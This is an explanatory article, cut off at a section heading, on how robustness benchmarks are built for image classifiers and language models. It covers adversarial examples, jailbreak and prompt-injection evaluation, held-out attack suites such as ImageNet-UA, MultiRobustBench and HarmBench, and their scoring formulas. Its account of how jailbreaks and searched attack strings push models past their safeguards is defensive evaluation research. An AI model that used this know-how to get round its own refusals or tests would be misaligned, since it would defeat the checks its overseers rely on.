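# Hand-Picked and Systematically Generated Attack Suites: Can Robustness Benchmarks Support Claims about Unknown Attacks?

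## What an attack suite measures, and the claims drawn from it

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how a machine-learning model performs when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers assemble a set of attacks, run them against the model and report how often it fails. The practice developed around image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and has since spread to the large language models behind chatbots. A company deciding whether to deploy a model cares less about the attacks in the test than about new ones people will try later, which no test can include. Researchers disagree about whether a score on chosen attacks supports any conclusion about attacks nobody has tried, and about how they would need to choose the attacks for it to do so.

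An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. The standard illustration for images comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, as OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recounts. Each shift goes in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, such shifts of size $\epsilon$ together move its output by $\epsilon m n$, so invisible changes to many thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output.

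The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it ought to refuse. Real jailbreaks concern dangerous or abusive requests, but Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, created a harmless substitute by training models never to write the word "purple". When asked what colour red and blue make, one trained model replied that the mixture lies somewhere between the two. Any input that makes such a model write "purple" is a successful jailbreak.

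### Attacks, suites and scores

An attack is a procedure that alters or constructs an input so that a model fails. The altered panda is one product of an attack, and running the same procedure on a thousand photographs yields a thousand altered pictures. Attacks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family. Small pixel changes are one family, and rotations of the picture are another. An attack suite is the set of attacks that a benchmark runs.

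Every attack suite assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard for image classifiers, and its most commonly reported ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, and every model faces the same package of attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) put the leading scores of the time at around 60 per cent and doubted that they would carry over to practical use, partly because changes of that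 size are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. A score can therefore be accurate for its threat model but not apply to the attackers a classifier would face in practice.

For classifiers the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still gets right under attack. A classifier that labels 620 of 1,000 attacked pictures correctly scores 62 per cent. For language models the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model fail. This rate depends on more choices than robust accuracy does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates often count goals instead of attempts, and treat a goal as reached if any one of many attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds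 with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ that is 0.98. The 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 responses to choose from and the other had one; their reported success rates were 89 and 31 per cent.

A person or program must also decide what counts as a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests, without any attack in the ordinary sense, produced a success rate of 100 per cent when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50 per cent when a language model graded the answers. Comparisons between models can be misleading even when the same judge grades all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two models each truly fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions, the models' expected success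 rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

### Three claims

Authors draw three claims from a good score on an attack suite, and they do not always distinguish between them. The narrowest is that the model withstands the attacks in the suite, as they were run and on the inputs tested. A broader claim is that it withstands the population of attacks from which the evaluators drew the suite. The broadest is that it withstands attacks that no one has listed.

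In principle, moving from the modest claim to the claim about a population is ordinary statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it with a clinical trial. If 65 per cent of treated patients survive three years, against 40 per cent of the rest, the result describes the people in the trial, and it supports a claim about future patients only if the people in the trial represent them. On this view, an attack success rate is an estimate of a population quantity, so evaluators should describe the population. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreaking studies often leave it vague. A larger sample also cannot settle whether the quantity is a sensible measure of safety.

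Claiming robustness to attacks outside any list is like promising recovery to patients with a disease that nobody in the trial had. Yet security requires this claim. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because establishing it means showing that no attack gets through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the field, similarly says that the worth of a protective measure depends on how it performs against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. It adds that new measures often look powerful but soon prove weak against types of attack their designers had not foreseen.

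Evaluators commonly try to get closer to supporting the widest claim by holding some attacks out. A held-out attack is one that the evaluator knows but the developers did not use to build the defence. An unknown attack is one that neither the developers nor the suite's designers have included. Success on a held-out attack is useful because it rules out the possibility that the model merely learned the particular attacks in its training. But somebody thought of the held-out attack, implemented it and judged it worth including, and whatever brought it to mind may also make it resemble the attacks that the developers trained on. Unknown attacks have not been selected in this way, so robustness to held-out attacks does not automatically extend to them.

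Kim and colleagues' purple experiment shows that a model can resist every tested attack from one family and still fail against most new attacks from the same family. The researchers, who had full access to the models, ran an automated search for strings of text that made the trained models write the forbidden word when added to a question. They retrained the models on ten of these strings, then tested them on ten others that the same search had found using the earlier versions. All three models, small ones from 2023, resisted every time. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, resistance fell to 8.7 per cent, 0 per cent and 7.7 per cent, the last only after they dropped the prompt format used in training. The ten test strings were properly held out, and the perfect score was a fair result for strings that work on the earlier model. Strings made for the retrained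 model lay outside that population, even though the same method produced them.

### Why a partial suite can only overstate the worst case

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the figure that matters for security is the worst one. Let $C$ be the full set of attack families that the threat model allows, $S$ the part of it that a suite tests, and $R_c$ the model's robust accuracy against the best attack in family $c$. Then

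$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c .$$

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, state the inequality for prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text an AI agent reads. The inequality also holds for other kinds of attack, because adding members to a set can never raise its minimum. The two sides are equal only if the suite includes a weakest family.

Five invented families, with an invented classifier's robust accuracy against each, make the effect easy to see.

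| Attack family | All five tested | Stickers left out | Blur left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Rotations | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Blur | 78% | 78% | – |
| Colour shifts | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Stickers on the object | 15% | – | 15% |
| Average | 60% | 71.25% | 55.5% |
| Minimum | 15% | 62% | 15% |

The classifier is the same in every column. Removing stickers from the suite raises the classifier's worst-case score from 15 to 62 per cent and its average by about 11 points. Removing blur lowers the average and leaves the worst-case score unchanged. The average over a partial suite can therefore be too high or too low, while the worst-case score can only be too high. Even the full suite's average of 60 per cent is a poor guide to how the classifier will do against an attacker who can choose between attacks, since that attacker will use stickers and succeed on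 85 pictures in 100.

A suite may also overstate a defence's robustness by running a weak attack from a family that contains a stronger one. As Kim and colleagues note, a defence's success against any one attack is only an upper bound on its strength. Damianakis and Psounis cite a recent example. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36 per cent when the attacker was restricted to a single technique. An attacker free to use any technique should do at least as well as one restricted to a single technique, so the general search evidently missed many attacks that would have worked.

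The other effect is that an attacker can choose a different attack for each input, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as safe only if it survives every attack in the suite. If two families each leave 80 per cent of pictures correctly classified but fool the model on different pictures, only 60 per cent survive both. In the invented example, the four families other than stickers fool the classifier on 38, 29, 22 and 26 per cent of pictures. Those shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so between zero and 62 per cent of pictures could survive all four, depending on how much the failures overlap. Real suites can produce results near the bottom of such a range. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranked 16 image models on 180 attacks and found that no defence beat random guessing on worst-case performance across many attacks. It also found that trends that held for single attacks did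 not necessarily hold for the whole set.

The inequality concerns only the choice of attacks. A judge that counts harmless answers as successful jailbreaks can make a model look weaker than it is and mask some of the overstatement of its robustness.

### Choosing attacks and drawing them

How much a partial suite overstates robustness depends on which attacks it omits, and so on how researchers chose the suite. They may use judgement to pick attacks they consider strong, varied or realistic. Or they may define a sampling frame, an explicit list or space of attacks, and draw from it at random, which, unlike judgement, gives each attack in the frame a known chance of inclusion.

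Suppose the frame lists 200 attacks and the evaluators draw 20 at random. Each attack then has a 10 per cent chance of entering the suite. A family with ten members on the list has about a 34 per cent chance of being absent, and evaluators who find that too high can draw from each family separately. Probabilities like these allow a statistician to put a margin of error on a claim about the whole list. Nobody can calculate them for a hand-picked suite, because the evaluators may have left out an attack that they forgot, thought old-fashioned or found needed a lot of compute.

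Hand-picked requests can also fail to represent the intended population without anyone noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues re-read the test requests in one published jailbreak study, which had ten hand-written ones for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. They judged that answering one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break the provider's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be acceptable. A high success rate on those ten was therefore weak evidence of unsafe behaviour.

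Random sampling also has limits. An attack missing from the sampling frame cannot be selected, so even a perfect sample supports claims only about the population the frame covers. Sampling is also much better for estimating an average than for finding a minimum. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A specialist who suspects where the weakness lies may find it quickly. Expert judgement can therefore bring the tested minimum closer to the true one, but it cannot give a probability that it has done so.

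Researchers take four positions on what can support claims about unknown attacks. Some rely on a curated and varied suite of held-out attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such suite, ImageNet-UA, to test classifiers on attacks absent from their training. Others want evaluators to define a space of attacks and sample or generate the suite from it, so that they can report coverage, meaning how much of the space the suite exercises. A third group gives most weight to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or searches for against a particular defence after its developers have finalised it. A fourth accepts only a mathematical bound, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can push performance below a certain level.

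## The case for a curated suite of held-out attacks

A benchmark can test only a subset of possible attacks. *MultiRobustBench* notes that infinitely many alterations to an image leave its category unchanged to a human viewer. Those who favour curation want people who know how models fail to choose the subset. These experts would assemble attacks that work by different mechanisms, forbid developers from training on them, and measure how much lower accuracy is on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. A small fall suggests that the model learned something more general than how to resist its training attacks.

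Inferring robustness to unknown attacks from robustness to held-out ones is ordinary induction. If a defence has withstood several mechanisms that its developers never used, it has some chance of withstanding the next. The inference is stronger when the held-out attacks differ more from the training attacks and from each other, because a good score is then less likely to be due to resemblance. Kang and colleagues illustrate the practical need with online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers that have learned only from the previous generation of advertisements.

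### Measuring the fall in accuracy

When Kang and colleagues published the first version of their paper in 2019, the leading defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training so that it learns to classify the altered pictures correctly. Researchers usually tested the model with the same kind of attack it was trained on. Most of these attacks obeyed an $L_p$ limit on how much the pixels could change. The $L_\infty$ limit caps the largest change to any pixel, $L_1$ caps the sum of all the changes, and $L_2$ caps the square root of the sum of their squares.

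The 2019 version used ten attacks. Three kept their changes within $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ limits, and three more applied the same limits to the image's compressed JPEG form. Elastic warped the image, while Fog, Snow and Gabor laid fog, snowflakes or a striped noise pattern over it. Each attack used a search to adjust the distortion to make the particular classifier err.

Comparing a model's results across such different attacks requires matching their strengths, but the size of a fog pattern and the size of a pixel shift have no common unit. Kang and colleagues first looked at the altered pictures and chose the widest range of sizes at which people could still recognise the object. Appearance alone can mislead because an attack uses the full distortion it is allowed only when the defence is strong, so they calibrated the range against models trained to resist that same attack. For CIFAR-10,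 they began with a barely visible distortion and kept doubling it until the accuracy of a model trained against the attack fell below 40 per cent.

Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, compares a model with others that had the advantage of training against the attack. For a model $M$ and an attack $A$ at six calibrated sizes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$,

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)} .$$

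Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$, adversarial training accuracy, is the accuracy of a model trained against $A$ at the same distortion size. The table below compares the published $\mathrm{ATA}$ values for Elastic on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, with the accuracies of an invented model.

| Size of Elastic distortion | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
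|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against Elastic (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Invented model (%) | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 242 |

The invented model's UAR is $100 \times 242/402.3$, or about 60. A score near 100 would mean the model did about as well as one prepared for the attack. The score depends heavily on the range of attack sizes. The same model would score 89 on the two smallest sizes alone and 15 on the two largest. Kang and colleagues warn that too narrow a range can reverse a conclusion about which model is more robust.

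This score can be used to measure how much robustness carries over from one attack to another. Models trained against Elastic at sizes 2, 4 and 8 scored 68, 81 and 91 against Elastic. The same models scored 37, 36 and 31 against the $L_\infty$ attack, so training against larger Elastic distortions gave slightly less protection from $L_\infty$. Training against $L_1$ carried over better, perhaps because $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ attacks both change pixel values directly. Scores against $L_\infty$ rose from 50 to 59 as the $L_1$ training distortion grew.

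Training on several attacks at once, an obvious remedy, worked poorly. One model trained jointly on $L_\infty$ and Elastic reached about 90 per cent accuracy against both on its training images, but only 35 per cent against $L_\infty$ and 74 per cent against Elastic on new images. A second run that differed only in its random starting point gave 47 and 44 per cent. Joint training did succeed at small distortions, but Kang and colleagues doubted that it would protect a model from a third attack unlike either of the two. They also thought that their figures might overstate how well robustness carries over, because their attacks ran for only 200 steps and another team had found that one apparently robust model did much worse when the attack ran for a million.

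### Choosing the attacks

For routine testing, the 2019 version recommended starting with four of its ten attacks: $L_1$, the $L_2$ form of JPEG, Elastic and Fog. It chose Elastic and Fog because scores against them correlated weakly with scores against the others. A 2023 revision introduced the suite called ImageNet-UA, which has nineteen attacks. The revision no longer counts the three plain $L_p$ attacks, treats JPEG as one attack, keeps Elastic, Fog, Snow and Gabor, and adds fourteen more. It describes every attack except Elastic, which adapts an earlier method, as new, but four of those eighteen (JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) were already in the 2019 version.

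Each of the nineteen attacks uses a formula that turns a picture and a set of adjustable numbers into an altered picture, and a limit on those numbers caps the distortion's strength. In Wood, for example, the numbers bend a pattern of concentric rings like those in a plank. A search then moves the numbers step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls them back whenever they exceed the limit. Kang and colleagues wanted attacks that run quickly, work on any set of pictures and have an exact limit.

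These requirements ruled out many published attacks. Kang and colleagues excluded attacks that rely on a separate image-generating model, because these are hard to limit and can be unstable. They also excluded one method that rotates and shifts the image, because they considered its brute-force search over many positions too slow, and attacks that require making a physical object.

The core set consists of eight of the nineteen attacks, chosen for their diversity and their effectiveness on models of different sizes: Wood, Glitch, JPEG, Gabor, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Elastic and Snow. Developers may use the other eleven to tune a defence but may not use the core eight before the test. The attacker has full access to the model, and the rules bar defences that prevent the attacker from computing which direction increases the error.

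The score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is the plain average of a classifier's accuracy against the set $\mathbf{A}$ of eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathbf{A}} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_A, f) .$$

Each attack has low, medium and high settings, and the headline figures use the medium one. Unlike UAR, UA2 is not divided by what a specially trained model could achieve, so a low score may reflect a hard attack as well as a poor defence. As a partial check, human raters identified 95.4 per cent of the unaltered pictures and 91.2 per cent of the altered ones. Glitch was the exception, as raters identified only 80.2 per cent of its pictures and marked 16 per cent as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the classifiers' errors on Glitch may therefore reflect pictures that no longer show their subject clearly.

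Searching for damaging distortions mattered as much as choosing the type of distortion. In one comparison, 1,000 random tries per picture left a classifier with an average accuracy of 74.1 per cent, while a directed search brought it down to 7.2 per cent. Searching also changed which models looked best, so a suite of random fog and blur would have favoured the model that was weaker against optimised attacks. Against random versions of the core attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 55.2 per cent and one trained against the $L_2$ attack scored 43.2 per cent. Against the optimised versions, the ordinary network scored 1.6 per cent and the other 13.9 per cent.

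### Which defences did best

The results in the 2023 revision show why testing a model on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how well it resists unfamiliar ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet for some of the revision's models. The attacks in the $L_\infty$ column can change pixel values by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | $L_\infty$ attack | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
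|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |
| ViT-base, trained against $L_\infty$ | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against $L_\infty$ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, trained against $L_2$ | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, trained against $L_\infty$ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
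| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |

The ConvNeXt-base model kept 58 per cent accuracy against the kind of attack it was trained on and averaged 22.3 per cent against the eight others. The ResNet-50 trained the same way scored 38.9 and 10 per cent. Among the three ResNet-50 models, training against $L_2$ gave the best UA2, even though training against $L_\infty$ did better on the $L_\infty$ attack, then the most common measure of robustness. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend $L_2$ training as the baseline for future work.

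DINOv2, the leader, was pre-trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures and had no adversarial training. Kang and colleagues later attacked it with AutoAttack, a stronger search and the standard package behind the RobustBench leaderboard. Its accuracy against $L_\infty$ changes fell to zero, even at half the distortion size shown in the table. The ResNet-50 trained against $L_\infty$ fell only from 38.9 to 33.8 per cent at the size shown. The eight core attacks use the same basic search that had made DINOv2 look moderately robust to $L_\infty$, so DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7 may be partly due to the weakness of that search.

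Other gains came from methods designed for generality. On the CIFAR-10 version of the suite, combining $L_\infty$ training with PixMix, a way of varying the training pictures, raised UA2 from 41.4 to 47.4 per cent. A method that learns to generate its own training distortions reached 51.1 per cent, against 39.8 for the better of two standard $L_p$-trained models. Its developers designed it to resist several $L_p$ attacks together, but it also helped against warping, snow and pixelation. Curated suites are meant to reveal such benefits, which an evaluation on $L_p$ attacks alone could not have shown.

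### Averages and worst cases

*MultiRobustBench*, also from 2023, tests more attack strengths and reports the worst result as well as the average. Its nine attack types are the three $L_p$ attacks, colour shifts, small spatial shifts, Elastic, two forms of JPEG, and an attack that keeps the image close to the original according to an estimate of human perception. Each runs at 20 strengths on CIFAR-10, for a total of 180 attacks. The rules do not forbid training on attacks in the suite. The defences had trained on some attacks or none, but never on all nine types, so the scores mix familiar attacks with unfamiliar ones.

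The main score is the competitiveness ratio. Like UAR it compares a model $h$ with one trained for the attack, but it takes the ratio separately for each attack $P$. The average and worst-case versions are

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)} .$$

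In principle, $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the best accuracy any model can reach against $P$. Nobody knows that figure, so *MultiRobustBench* substitutes the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small standard network, after training against $P$. The way results are combined has a large effect on the score. If the six Elastic sizes in the earlier example count as six attacks, the same twelve accuracies give the invented model a UAR of 60, an average competitiveness ratio of 51 and a worst-case ratio of 9.

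The gap was larger still among the 16 real defences, where the best average ratio was 67.76 and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. At its weakest point, the defence with the best worst case was about a thirtieth as accurate as a specially trained small network. The three defences with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the average. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest, and no defence scored above 38.48 against Elastic, averaged over the attack's strengths.

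A developer who watches only the average can approve changes that leave the worst case unchanged or make it worse. When *MultiRobustBench* trained a model for longer, its average ratio generally rose but its worst-case ratio fell. The Elastic attack accounted for the fall, as the worst ratio improved on every other attack type. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14 but had little effect on the worst case.

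Another measure, the stability constant, is meant to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, which a raw difference in accuracy cannot do. It uses pairs of attacks, one familiar and one from the test set, of nearly equal strength, where strength is the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained against the attack. The constant is the largest ratio, across these pairs, of the difference in the defence's accuracy to the difference in strength. Suppose the trained ResNet-18 errs on 40 per cent of pictures under a familiar attack and 42 per cent under an unfamiliar one. If a defence keeps 60 per cent accuracy against the first and 20 per cent against the second, the constant is at least $40/2 = 20$. The second attack is barely harder for a model trained against it, so most of the 40-point fall comes from the defence's lack of preparation.

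### The same design for language models

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA, applied the approach to language models in *HarmBench*. They collected 18 attack methods, mostly from published work, and ran them against 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, and no model withstood every attack. They also trained a model to resist one family of attacks, which search automatically for text that makes a model comply. It resisted that family well but improved less against attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request. They suggested that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks for robustness to generalise.

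MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The benchmark's main metric is how far a model's safety score falls when a jailbreak is added to ordinary hazardous requests. It therefore compares performance with and without an attack, whereas ImageNet-UA supports a comparison of familiar attacks with unfamiliar ones. The second comparison is difficult for commercial chatbots because an outside evaluator would need a list of the jailbreaks each company used in training to tell which attacks in the suite are held out.

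### Does the authors' choice decide the result?

Critics of curated suites object that whoever selects the attacks also largely determines the result. ImageNet-UA shows how convenience can shape the selection. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the method gave fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers as examples of unforeseen attacks that might defeat a model, but the 2023 suite leaves out physical attacks because they are laborious to carry out. Its nearest substitute, Prison, alters pixels only inside bars drawn across the picture and is not one of the eight core attacks. The suite also requires that a directed search can adjust every attack, so all nineteen attacks share a method, however different their pictures look, and the suite does not cover attackers who work in some other way.

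Suites also reuse one another's attacks. *MultiRobustBench* took three of its nine attack types from the 2019 version of Kang and colleagues' paper and most of the others from earlier publications. Reusing code makes results comparable, but two suites that share attacks can agree without providing independent evidence.

The mix of attacks can determine the ranking even when every measurement is correct. DINOv2 leads the table above largely because of Kaleidoscope, an attack that lays coloured polygons over the picture. DINOv2 scored 46.2 per cent against it, while the ViT-base and ConvNeXt-base models scored 8.1 and 2.5. Without Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 would drop to third, averaging 25.1 per cent over the remaining seven attacks, behind ViT-base at 28.3 and ConvNeXt-base at 25.2. The method gives no criterion for deciding whether Kaleidoscope belongs in the suite. Fog was one of four recommended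 attacks in 2019 but is not among the core eight.

Weighting attacks equally assumes that attackers are equally likely to use each one. Kang and colleagues define UA2 as expected accuracy against an attack drawn at random from a population, then represent that population with the eight core attacks, each equally likely. The average competitiveness ratio also depends on how often each attack occurs. Neither paper includes data on how often real attackers use snow or warping.

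Another difficulty is that anyone can download the attacks, so the ban on training against the core eight works only if developers obey it. Even those who do may tune their defences on the other eleven, some of which closely resemble core attacks. Whirlpool warps the picture much as Elastic does, and Fog obscures it much as Snow does. Tuning a defence on Whirlpool therefore in effect prepares it for Elastic, even though Elastic is meant to be held out.

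Competition can inflate the top score even if no defence was trained on the suite. Suppose 20 defences are equally robust to attacks in general, but their suite scores vary independently around the true level because some happen to do better against these eight attacks. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 5.6 points too high. Developers who copy the winner will also copy whatever helped it against these particular attacks.

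### How the suites' designers answer

The papers concede part of this. Kang and colleagues write that ImageNet-UA cannot guarantee robustness to all conceivable attacks, and in 2019 they presented their method as a supplement to established tests, including thorough attacks within a single threat model. *MultiRobustBench* acknowledges that it covers only CIFAR-10, because running 180 attacks on large networks and images takes too much computation. It also accepts only deterministic defences with gradients an attacker can use, so it may misjudge other kinds. Its maintainers planned to add new attacks as researchers published them, which would keep the suite current, but scores from different years would then not be comparable.

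Some of the objections can be addressed within the curated approach. Both papers report results for individual attacks, so readers can see that Kaleidoscope determines the order at the top of the ranking. Readers who distrust equal weights can apply others or look at the minimum. Separating tuning attacks from test attacks reduces the temptation to train on the test attacks, and designers could strengthen the separation by assigning whole mechanisms, such as warping, to either tuning or testing. None of these measures helps with mechanisms the designers did not think of.

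The better answer is that the objection is much weaker against bad scores than against good ones. If the attacks leave the pictures recognisable and the measurements are sound, a defence's failure against Elastic is real, whatever the reason for including that attack. The selection of attacks cannot explain away the fall from 58 to 22.3 per cent, or the worst-case ratio of 3.30. Curated suites have therefore given good evidence that robustness to familiar attacks often does not carry over to others. Only high scores could be evidence that a particular defence will withstand attacks nobody has listed. Neither paper found a defence that did well across its whole suite, so neither could check whether such a defence would also resist attacks invented afterwards.

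## The case for sampling or generating attacks from a defined space

Kaleidoscope alone determines which classifier ranks first on ImageNet-UA, and the method has no rule for deciding whether it belongs in the suite. Other researchers want to settle such questions before anyone picks an attack. Evaluators would first define a space of possible attacks by listing the components or categories an attack can have. They would then use a fixed rule to draw attacks from that space or search it for them.

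Evaluators who disagree about particular attacks could still agree on a rule for sampling or generating them. Readers could then see which parts of the defined space a suite leaves untested, which a hand-picked list does not show. Evaluators could also reuse the rule to replace attacks that developers have trained on. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) criticizes designers of image tests for usually selecting distortions without an objective criterion. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed collections of jailbreaks are inadequate because new ones keep emerging as variants and combinations of known attacks.

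A rule may pick attacks at random or search for ones that succeed. A claim about the whole space requires random selection, but that mostly yields weak attacks. For *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gathered entries from two public competitions. Only about 2 per cent of the distinct entries succeeded, even though the contestants were trying to make them work. Most designers of generated suites therefore search for successful attacks.

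### Selecting by measured overlap

Laugros and colleagues studied common corruptions, such as blur, noise and poor lighting, which degrade images without an attacker. Researchers had already advised against testing classifiers on attacks whose results are closely correlated, and Laugros and colleagues wanted to extend that advice to corruptions. They say two corruptions overlap if a model that learns to handle one also handles the other better.

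To measure the overlap of corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of the same network with the same settings. Model $m_1$ sees pictures altered by $c_1$ during training, $m_2$ sees pictures altered by $c_2$, and a standard model $s$ sees only clean ones. They then corrupt the test pictures in the same two ways and measure each model's accuracy on the clean and corrupted versions. Dividing a model's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its accuracy on clean ones gives its robustness score, $R$. The overlapping score is

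$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption. Some invented robustness scores show how this works.

| Model | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|
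| Standard | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Trained on blur | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained on noise | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Training on blur raises the noise score by 0.20, while training on noise raises it by 0.50, a ratio of 0.4. Training on noise raises the blur score by 0.10, while training on blur raises it by 0.40, a ratio of 0.25. The overlap is the average of the two ratios, 0.325. Identical corruptions score 1. A score of 0 is harder to interpret because the formula averages the two ratios before replacing a negative result with 0, so harm in one direction can cancel a benefit in the other.

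Laugros and colleagues applied the score to ImageNet-C, a standard test with fifteen corruptions. They trained thirty models, which took two weeks on a single graphics processor. Two different network designs gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly with each other, and the wider group of corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped significantly.

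They called the benchmark unbalanced because its average reflects robustness to blur more than robustness to changes in brightness. To check, they compared four models known to do well on ImageNet-C with a standard ResNet-50. The table gives error rates, where lower is better, weighted by those of AlexNet, an older network. The first column averages the eight corruptions that overlap most, and the second the other seven. Border paints over the edge of the picture, and Obstruction paints over a square inside it. Neither is part of ImageNet-C.

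| Model | Eight overlapping | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four models improved more on the overlapping corruptions. ANT gained 21 points on those and 5 on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's imbalance, since the designers of three of the models had used ImageNet-C to measure robustness. The figures are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it, because robustness to noise and blur may be easier to improve.

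Border and Obstruction had an overlap score of zero with each of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, and three of the four supposedly robust models performed worse on them than the standard network did. The score had correctly identified a gap in a widely used benchmark. But Laugros and colleagues found the two corruptions by inventing a batch of candidates, including rain and sheared images, and scoring each one. Designers can use the score to check whether a candidate adds something new, but someone must think of the candidate first.

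They suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already included. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), developed overlap into a method for generating whole benchmarks. Under the simple rule, the benchmark still depends on which corruption the designers start with. If A overlaps with both B and C, but B and C do not overlap with each other, starting with A yields a benchmark of one corruption and starting with B yields one of two. The designers also set each corruption's strength, such as the 10 to 45 pixels that Border covers, and choose the network on which they measure overlap. Treating balance as desirable is a value judgement too. Laugros and colleagues hold that robustness to several kinds of blur is worth no more than robustness to changes in lighting, but blur might matter more to someone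 whose camera shakes.

### Generating attacks from a language of components

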